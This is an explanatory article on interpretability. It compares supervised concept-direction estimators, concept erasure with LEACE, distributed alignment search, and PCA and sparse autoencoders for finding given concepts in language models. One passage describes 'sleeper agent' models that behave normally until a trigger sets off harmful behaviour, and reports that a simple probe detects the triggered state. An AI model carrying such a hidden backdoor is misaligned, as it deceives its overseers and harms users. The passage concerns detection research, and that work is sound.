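# Sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and the study of given concepts

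## Concepts, directions and the claim to be tested

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Interpretability researchers study how those numbers relate to properties that people can name, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the language of a sentence. Some researchers pick a property first, collect examples labelled for it, and compute where it shows up in the numbers. Others run an algorithm over the numbers without any labels and then inspect the patterns it finds. The best-known algorithms of this second kind are principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the numbers from a few active units out of many. Researchers disagree about whether these algorithms are useful to someone who already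 has a particular property in mind.

### Activations and directions

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of *d* numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. In current models *d* is often several thousand. We can treat an activation as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. An activation's score along a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is large when the activation points the same way as the direction, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point opposite ways. With *d* = 2, the activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 along (0.8, −0.6).

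Such a score tells a researcher something only if the direction lines up with a property of the input. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks do have directions of this kind. The phrase has older uses in psychology, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it its present sense. In their account a feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. Each feature has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

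activation = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Here *z*₁ might be how strongly the text is about cats and *a*₁ the vector that "cat" contributes. The *z* values can depend on the text in very complicated ways, and only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

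*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three ideas that go by the name "linear representation hypothesis". The first is that the differences between paired words ("woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king") all lie along a common line. The second is that a linear formula applied to the activation predicts whether the output will be French or English. The third is that adding a fixed vector to the activation switches the output from English to French and leaves other concepts alone. The paper proves that the three agree if one replaces the ordinary dot product with a specially chosen one. But the proof covers only the model's last layer, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out, and most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

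"The direction for cat" can mean two different vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector that reads the feature back out, and illustrates the difference with two features, cat and happy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cat adds (1, 0) and happy adds (0.6, 0.8), so a text with both has the activation (1.6, 0.8). The dot product of this activation with cat's own vector is 1.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6 of it. The dot product with (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to happy's vector, is exactly 1. The best vector for detecting a concept may therefore differ from the vector the concept adds, so researchers have to specify which one they mean by its direction.

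The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a counterexample shows only that one particular feature is not a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and dataset for each claim, and to state whether the property can merely be read from the activations or whether the model relies on it to produce its output.

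One of their cases shows how much the result can depend on the choice of property. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the probes were trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead. Anyone who had tested only for colour could easily have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

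### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but surely more than a few thousand properties matter for predicting text. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

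They showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When most features were present on most inputs, the network represented the two most important features as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, much as PCA might have done. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

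When directions overlap, the presence of one feature changes the scores of others, an effect called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three scores are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the features exactly. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no features in it. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input.

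How sparse the features must be depends on how one reads them out. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to read every feature with a dot product, and that the number cannot be much lower. With more elaborate, nonlinear decoding, *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough.

PCA returns at most *d* directions, so it cannot list all the features of a layer that holds more than *d*. A sparse autoencoder can have as many units as the researcher chooses. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on sparse autoencoders trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the 2022 toy models prompted much of the effort to decode superposition with sparse autoencoders. But the extra units are only candidate features. Shi and colleagues caution that learning more directions does not guarantee that the network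 itself uses them.

A linear probe's poor performance is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. Suppose two sparse features share a single dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it by the same amount. A linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rarely both are active at once, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

### What counts as a concept

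Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for features that nobody yet understands, such as a chemical regularity inside a protein-folding model. But a concept has to mean something to a person, and there are two main ways to make that requirement precise.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In its text experiments, which use a collection of short biographies, gender is a concept with two outcomes and profession is a concept with 28. In its speech experiments, the concepts include the speaker's identity and the class of speech sound. Each input is labelled with its outcome. A concept with many outcomes usually needs more than one direction, so the paper uses the term "concept subspace" for the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few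 chosen directions.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, instead define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input has or lacks, and in practice they identify it with a description in words. Their examples from news headlines include "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Cats or cat-related topics". Either description can be written before anyone has labelled a headline for it.

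One can usually translate between a description and a random variable. Annotators, human or machine, can mark each text according to the description, and their marks are the labels of a two-valued random variable. In the other direction, the variable "profession" becomes 28 descriptions. The translation can be ambiguous because a short name can fit more than one set of labels. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" in the experiments of Park and colleagues is the step from words like "king" to words like "queen", whereas in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet it is gender bias in sentences about nurses. A direction that is right for one of these may be wrong for the other, and labels make clear which one the researcher means.

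A given concept is one that the researcher chose before looking at the activations, such as gender in the question "Where does this model encode gender?" A researcher who asks "What does this model encode?" is looking for discovered concepts, which are named only after an algorithm has found a direction or a cluster. Peng and colleagues treat a given concept as an input to the task and a discovered concept as an output. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of work on image networks, makes the same distinction between predefined and mined concepts.

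Whether a concept is given or discovered depends only on whether it is named before or after the search. A researcher can look for gender, for example, or can come across it among ten thousand unnamed directions and then have to name it. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, note that methods without labels postpone labelling but do not remove the need for it.

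### The claim and three ways to read it

Naowarat and colleagues compare five methods for computing a concept subspace from labelled examples. They leave out PCA and sparse autoencoders because, although such methods may find interpretable subspaces after the fact, they "cannot be used to analyze given concepts of interest". They make this claim to explain the scope of their comparison, and neither argue for it at length nor test it. Other researchers have tried to use sparse autoencoders for this purpose, and Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations on concepts that the evaluators had chosen beforehand.

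One of the five methods in the comparison is PCA applied to the average activation of each labelled class, so the remark cannot be an objection to the algebra of PCA. The excluded methods differ in that they do not use labels. The remark also cannot follow from the definition of a concept subspace, which allows any subspace to be a concept subspace for gender, though perhaps a very bad one. Naowarat and colleagues judge the quality of a subspace by training probes inside and outside it and measuring how well they predict gender and other concepts. They could in principle run the same measurements on a direction from a sparse autoencoder. The remark therefore depends on the meaning of "cannot", which has at least three readings.

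The claim may mean that researchers cannot make the method target a chosen concept. A researcher interested in gender, for example, cannot specify that concept and must take whatever directions the algorithm returns. This reading concerns procedure, so assessing it requires examining what goes into the computation: the quantity that the algorithm minimises or maximises, the data, and the choices left to the researcher. How well the resulting directions match gender is not relevant, because a method can return a direction that matches gender without having been set up to find one.

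A much stronger reading is that the output stays useless for the given concept even afterwards, because no one can link any of the discovered directions to it. Schwalbe's review lists mining concepts without labels and then comparing them with the given one as a way to find out whether a layer holds information about that concept, which assumes that such links can be made. Testing this reading requires actual attempts at matching. If "cannot" means "never", one sound match refutes it, so the main difficulty is deciding what makes a match sound. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, several of which apply here. The claim that a direction's scores predict gender is at a low level. The claim that the network stores gender along that direction is at a higher level, and the claim that changing the activation along it changes the output through the expected route is higher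 again. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the other two.

On the mildest reading, a researcher can find the direction that best matches a given concept among those a sparse autoencoder has learned, but would do better to estimate one from labels. Peng and colleagues hold roughly this view about acting on known concepts. Testing it requires a direct comparison between the sparse autoencoder and a competent supervised method, using the same concept, model, layer and labelled examples. Neither the design of the algorithm nor a single good match is enough to settle the question. The result is a matter of degree, and one method could be better at detecting a concept while the other is better at changing the model's output.

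## Estimating a concept's direction from labelled examples

A competent supervised method can be as simple as a subtraction. The researcher computes activations for texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, averages each group, and takes the difference:

Δμ = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes this difference in means from 50 positive and 50 negative samples. It then steers the model by adding a multiple of the difference to the activations at every step of text generation. Other estimators use the same labels in more elaborate ways and can give very different directions.

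### Comparing two classes

The difference in means solves a regression problem. Suppose we predict each activation *h* from its label *t* as *h* ≈ *tv* + *b*, choosing the vectors *v* and *b* to minimise the squared error. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best *v* is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label. For two classes, this vector points along Δμ.

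Logistic regression goes the other way and predicts the label from the activation. It gives each example the probability σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) of having the concept, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

loss = −(average of log σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) over positives) − (average of log(1 − σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)) over negatives)

which is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The weight vector *w* then serves as the concept's direction. Researchers who work on image networks call it a concept activation vector, a term that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for a sensitivity test. In the version that Pahde and colleagues describe, one takes the images containing the concept and checks, for each, whether a small step along the vector raises the network's score for some class. The result is the fraction of images for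 which it does, and a fraction near one half means that the concept makes little difference.

With few examples and many dimensions, logistic regression has no unique solution. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 visual concepts on 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and every classifier separated its training images perfectly. When this happens, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the length of the weight vector has no meaning, and even its direction depends on the optimisation algorithm. A penalty on large weights removes the problem, but the researcher then has to choose its strength.

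Linear discriminant analysis takes account of how much activations vary within a class. It chooses the *w* that maximises

(*w*·Δμ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies among examples of the same class and how the dimensions vary together. The numerator is the squared gap between the two classes' average scores, and the denominator is the variance of scores inside a class. The solution is *w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ, up to scale.

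### Reading and writing

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and the class means differ by Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the first dimension has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so Σ = diag(4, 1). Discriminant analysis multiplies Δμ by Σ⁻¹, which divides the first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The resulting direction, (0.25, 1), gives less weight to the noisier first dimension and is about 31 degrees from the difference in means. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the best threshold on the score along (0.25, 1) classifies 71 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 67 per cent along (1, 1).

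Now suppose we want to add the concept to an activation that lacks it. Adding the difference in means, (1, 1), moves the mean of the negative class exactly onto the mean of the positive class. No multiple of the discriminant direction, (0.25, 1), does this. The nearest, (0.29, 1.18), falls far short in the first dimension. So the difference in means suits adding a concept, while discriminant analysis suits detecting one. Logistic regression weights also suit detection, because logistic regression aims to separate the classes.

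In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) give a formula for converting a reading direction into a writing direction: cov(*h*, *z*)/var(*z*), where *z* = *w*·*h* is the score. In the example, this amounts to multiplying (0.25, 1) by the covariance matrix, which gives (1, 1) back. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the reading direction to locate a concept in an image, and the writing direction to find how the network's prediction changes with more or less of that concept.

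In real language models, the probe weights and the writing direction can be much further apart than 31 degrees. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between the probe weights and the writing direction that the formula gives was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, which is more than 70 degrees. The writing direction was almost identical to the difference in means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The probe weights were also less stable than the difference in means. When the researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84, against 0.99 for the difference in means.

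Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction by adding artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They recorded how each addition changed the activations and treated this change as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the difference in means was closer to the true direction, while classifier weights better separated the images with and without the concept. The first result is unsurprising because their true direction is a writing direction by definition.

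There are also directions between the reading direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, and the writing direction, Δμ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) obtains them with a single parameter, which gradually replaces Σ with a covariance that is equal in all directions. When the replacement is complete, Σ⁻¹ only rescales Δμ, so the reading and writing directions are the same.

The difference in means can include features other than the concept being studied. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature vectors, so Δμ includes the vector of every feature whose average strength differs between the two groups. For example, if a larger share of the women than of the men in a set of biographies are nurses, the difference in means for gender contains some of the vector for nursing. Researchers can balance the examples for nursing, but they cannot balance them for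 differences they haven't thought of.

### Many classes, and erasing a concept

For a concept with many classes, such as profession, multinomial logistic regression fits one weight vector per class, and these vectors span the concept subspace. Discriminant analysis uses the leading eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹Σ_b, where Σ_b is the covariance of the class means, because these directions maximise the ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

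Two other estimators use only the class means. Centroid PCA averages the activations of each class and finds the directions in which the averages vary most. The covariance estimator gives each class a label that is 1 for its members and 0 for all other examples, then computes the covariance of the activations with these labels. Its leading directions are those whose scores covary most with the labels. For class *k*, this covariance is *p*ₖ(μₖ − μ), where *p*ₖ is the class's share of the examples, μₖ its mean and μ the overall mean. With centred class means, the two methods therefore span the same subspace, and for two classes both give the line of Δμ.

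Some researchers want a concept's subspace in order to remove the concept, for instance to stop a hiring classifier from using gender. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently when activations and labels have zero covariance. Many edits would achieve that. LEACE makes the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance, and it works in three steps:

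1. Whiten the activations, which means multiplying them by a matrix *W* that gives every direction variance 1 and removes all correlations.
2. Compute the covariance of the whitened activations with the labels, and let *UU*ᵀ be the projection onto the directions it spans.
3. Undo the whitening. The complete projection is *P* = *W*⁻¹*UU*ᵀ*W*, and LEACE subtracts *P*(*x* − μ) from each activation *x*.

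In the worked example, LEACE computes each activation's score along the discriminant direction, (0.25, 1), and subtracts the matching multiple of the difference in means, (1, 1). Because these directions differ, the projection is oblique rather than orthogonal. An orthogonal projection that removes (1, 1) would also equalise the class means, but it would change the activations more. With equally common classes, the average squared change would be 3.0, against 2.1 for LEACE.

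According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes at most one direction (in whitened coordinates) for a two-valued concept. Even when the class means are equal, a linear score can still rank positive examples above negative ones better than chance.

### Learning a direction from interventions

The estimators so far don't use any information about what the model does with its activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which is trained on the model's output. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, with the concept as one of its intermediate variables.

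*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, and 30 + 47 does not. If we run the school algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry to zero, as in 30 + 47, the answer drops from 42 to 32. The corresponding interchange intervention runs the network on 17 + 25 but replaces part of an activation with the same part from a run on 30 + 47. If the network then answers 32, the replaced part plays the role of the carry, at least for this pair of sums.

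To find the right part, DAS multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix, swaps the first few coordinates with those from the other input, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after swapping match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In the original method, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number during training.

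A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation is needed. It computes "*p* and *q*" with two neurons, *h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*, and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the network runs with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, but *h*₁ is replaced with its value from *p* = *q* = 1. If *h*₁ stored *p*, the output would now be "true", but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". Rotating the two neurons' values back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to *p* and *q*, and swapping the values of these coordinates always has the predicted effect.

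Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on two larger tasks. In one, a network was given two pairs of objects and judged whether the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. It stored "these two are equal" separately from the objects themselves. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved as if it stored whether the first word implied the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", but further analysis showed that it held only the identities of the two words. Perfect accuracy therefore does not prove that a network stores the concept itself.

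*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS in which any invertible function can replace the rotation. This freedom is risky because a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen algorithm (Sutter and colleagues, 2025, cited in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

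### Four measures of a concept subspace

Naowarat and colleagues leave DAS out of their comparison because it is unclear how to apply it to the models they study, which do not generate text. They compare logistic regression, discriminant analysis, centroid PCA, the covariance estimator and LEACE, with a random subspace as a baseline. Their probes, trained on the part of each activation inside a subspace and on the remainder outside it, give four measures:

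- **Retention** is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the concept from the inside part. It should be high.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy of a probe that predicts the concept from the remainder. It should be low.
- **Purity** is the error rate of a probe that predicts some other concept from the inside part. It should be high.
- **Interference** is the error rate of a probe that predicts the other concept from the remainder. It should be low, because a high value means that erasing one concept damages the other.

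High retention with low leakage means that the subspace contains the concept, while high purity with low interference means that the two concepts are disentangled. Each measure has natural limits. Probes on the full activations of BERT, an older language model, predict gender with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5 per cent, so an ideal gender subspace would have a retention of 99.1 per cent and a leakage of 53.5 per cent.

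They also split the data three ways, using one part to estimate the subspace, another to train the probes and the last to test them. Earlier work on erasure often used the same examples to estimate the subspace and train the probes, which gives LEACE zero leakage by construction. With separate examples, leakage measures whether the erasure works on new data.

### Gender and profession in BERT

The table gives the results for the biographies as percentages. "Ideal" is the natural limit of each measure. Purity and interference here describe how well gender can still be predicted inside and outside the profession subspace.

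| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
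| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retain gender almost perfectly. But a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7 per cent accuracy after the logistic regression subspace is removed, compared with 58.6 per cent after the LEACE subspace is removed. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different subspaces that both retain the concept, and that BERT's activations hold redundant information about gender. Researchers who study the geometry of the gender subspace with a single estimator may therefore describe something that another estimator would not reproduce.

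The distinction between reading and writing explains much of this result. In the two-dimensional example, removing the reading direction (0.25, 1) leaves the class means about half as far apart as before, so a new probe can still detect the difference, whereas removing the difference in means leaves no gap. LEACE combines the two directions. In the table, its retention and purity equal those of discriminant analysis, while its leakage and interference are almost exactly those of the covariance estimator. The redundancy is still real, because the covariance estimator retains 99.1 per cent even though it uses an ordinary orthogonal projection.

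That changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify professions. Gender retention fell to 72.9 per cent for the covariance estimator but stayed at 95.9 for both discriminant analysis and LEACE. LEACE's gender leakage rose to 68.5.

Erasing gender with LEACE barely affected profession, whose error rate rose from 25.3 to 26.5 per cent, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 per cent. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of dimensions, because the single direction for gender is unlikely to overlap much with the subspace for 28 professions, whereas that larger subspace can easily include the gender direction. Professions that employ mostly women probably contribute too, because their average activations also differ from those of other professions in gender.

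### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

The second experiment uses HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech. The two concepts are the phone (speech sound), which has 39 classes, and the speaker's identity. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people, then trained and tested the probes on recordings of 40 other people. The purity column gives the error rate for phones inside the speaker subspace.

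| Estimator | Phone retention | Phone leakage | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Speaker purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| Centroid PCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
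| Ideal | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 |

LEACE has the best overall scores, but its phone leakage of 29.6 per cent is far above the ideal 7.8 per cent, so its guarantee of perfect erasure does not extend to new data. Phones and speakers are well disentangled, because erasing one leaves the other almost as easy to predict as before with every estimator.

No method finds a good speaker subspace. When LEACE estimated it from the same 40 people whose voices were used for the probes, it came close to the ideal on all four measures, so the difficulty is in generalising to new voices. Training on 1,172 speakers while keeping 40 dimensions raised retention to 60.9 per cent and lowered leakage to 39.7. With 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, retention reached 77.4 and leakage fell to 6.9, but purity dropped from 89.0 to 30.2 because the subspace also held much information about phones. Labels can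 cover all 39 phones but only a sample of the world's voices, and the same limit applies to faces and any other concept with an open-ended set of classes.

A subspace that holds almost nothing gets good scores for purity and interference, so those scores mean little when retention is low. Scores on the four measures are not directly comparable between models, because each model has its own ideal values.

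### What labels do not settle

Labelling can take little work when a concept has clear examples. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compute concept vectors for language models from as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. It is harder to know what the resulting direction represents.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that a probe's accuracy can be badly misleading. They trained a probe to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false alarms from other images without horses. Although the second probes had no pictures of the real concept among their positive examples, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The directions of the two probes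 had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of that similarity arises because they used the first probe to select the second one's training images. But the 74 per cent accuracy can only come from things that tend to accompany the concept, such as fields and fences in the case of horses.

They add that researchers closely examine directions from unsupervised methods, because these come unnamed, but rarely question directions estimated from labelled examples. Such a direction may represent something the examples share other than the labelled concept.

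A probe can also succeed by memorising. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and calculates

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A powerful probe that can learn any labelling will do well on both the real task and the control task, so its selectivity is low. Voita and Titov refined the idea in 2020 by measuring how simple a probe can be while still predicting the labels well. Neither method detects a probe that relies on a correlate, such as the fields around horses, because the activations represent the correlate too.

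Nor does either method establish that the model uses the concept. A layer may carry information that later layers ignore. Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction from the activation,

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and measures whether the model's performance suffers. In practice they repeated the removal with freshly trained probes, and the BERT results make it clear why. After the removal of a logistic regression subspace, gender was still 98.7 per cent predictable, so unchanged behaviour after one removal would say almost nothing about whether BERT uses gender.

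A change in behaviour is better evidence, but imperfect erasure can damage other concepts, and that damage may be what changes the output. Other researchers transplant the part of an activation that lies in the probe's subspace from one input to another, much as DAS does, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues warn that such interventions can work through pathways that the model does not normally use. They recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening.

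If the aim is only to detect something, it may not matter whether the model uses the direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the difference in means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Triggered inputs still scored higher along this direction than normal ones more than 99 per cent of the time.

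## How principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders choose directions

A method without labels has only the activations to work with. Suppose we have *n* activations of *d* numbers each and stack them as the rows of a matrix *A*. PCA, sparse autoencoders and several related methods look for two simpler matrices whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *ZD*

Each row of the dictionary *D* is a vector in activation space. Each row of *Z* is the code for one activation and lists how much of each dictionary vector to add to rebuild it. The rebuilt activation is the sum of feature vectors from the linear representation hypothesis, except that here both the vectors and their strengths are unknown.

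Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that four well-known methods minimise the same squared error, ‖*A* − *ZD*‖², and differ only in the constraints they put on *Z* and *D*.

| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | One entry per activation is 1, the rest are 0 | None |
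| PCA | None | Vectors have length 1 and are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes them, and few are non-zero | Usually, vectors have length 1 |

K-means sorts the activations into clusters and replaces each activation with its cluster's average. A French text about cats must therefore go into a single cluster, and the code cannot represent it as both French and about cats. In PCA, by contrast, nearly every component contributes to every activation. NMF can only add vectors, so its dictionary tends to contain parts, such as a rabbit's ears and fur. According to Barez and colleagues, most researchers who apply this idea to language models use a variant called Semi-NMF, because the models' activations contain negative numbers. Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but allows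 negative numbers in the dictionary.

Fel and colleagues ran k-means, PCA and NMF on the penultimate layer of three image networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. PCA had the lowest reconstruction error on every network (0.54 to 0.73, relative to the size of the activations), followed by NMF (0.57 to 0.75) and k-means (0.66 to 0.84). But none of PCA's code entries were zero, compared with 44 to 68 per cent for NMF and 95 per cent for k-means. PCA's directions also changed the most from one subset of the images to another. The researchers chose NMF as the best compromise, so they did not treat low reconstruction error as a goal in itself.

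### The direction of greatest variance

PCA starts by subtracting the mean activation. Let *a* be an activation after this step and *v* a direction. The variance of the scores *v*·*a* over the data is

variance along *v* = *v*ᵀ*Cv*

where *C* is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with no division into classes. The first principal component is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. To find it, we set the derivative of *v*ᵀ*Cv* − λ(*v*ᵀ*v* − 1) to zero, where the second term keeps the length of *v* at one. The result is *Cv* = λ*v*, so *v* must be an eigenvector of *C*. Multiplying both sides by *v*ᵀ shows that the variance along *v* is λ. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

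The same direction also gives the best reconstruction. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖*a*‖² = (*v*·*a*)² + ‖*a* − (*v*·*a*)*v*‖²

The left side does not depend on *v*, so any increase in the average squared score (the variance) reduces the average squared error by the same amount. PCA finds each later component by repeating the search among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no set of *k* directions rebuilds the data with a smaller squared error than the first *k* components.

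The right angles are a problem when concepts overlap. Suppose again that cat adds (1, 0) to an activation and happy adds (0.6, 0.8), and that the two occur equally often and independently of each other. The covariance matrix is then proportional to

*C* = (1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64)

with eigenvectors (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89) and eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first component is the direction of cat plus happy, and the second is the direction of cat minus happy. Together they describe the data perfectly, but neither is the direction of cat or of happy.

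### Concepts with little variance

A concept that is present in a share *p* of the inputs and adds a vector of length δ contributes *p*(1 − *p*)δ² to the variance along that vector. This is zero when the concept is always present. Fel and colleagues give the example of pictures of dogs, where PCA may miss the dog's head because every picture contains one. Rare concepts also contribute little variance unless their vectors are long. A concept that occurs in one text out of a thousand needs a vector about 16 times as long to contribute as much variance as a concept that occurs in half of them.

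PCA can also rank the component that best reflects a concept below another, even when the concept is common. In the two-class example of the previous section, the class means differed by (1, 1) and the variances within each class were 4 and 1. If we pool the classes, the covariance matrix is (4.25, 0.25; 0.25, 1.25). Its first eigenvector is only 5 degrees from the noisy first axis and 40 degrees from the difference in means. A threshold on the first component classifies 61 per cent of examples correctly, while a threshold on the second, which has less than a third of the variance, classifies 67 per cent correctly. The difference in means also gets 67 per cent, and discriminant analysis gets 71 per cent.

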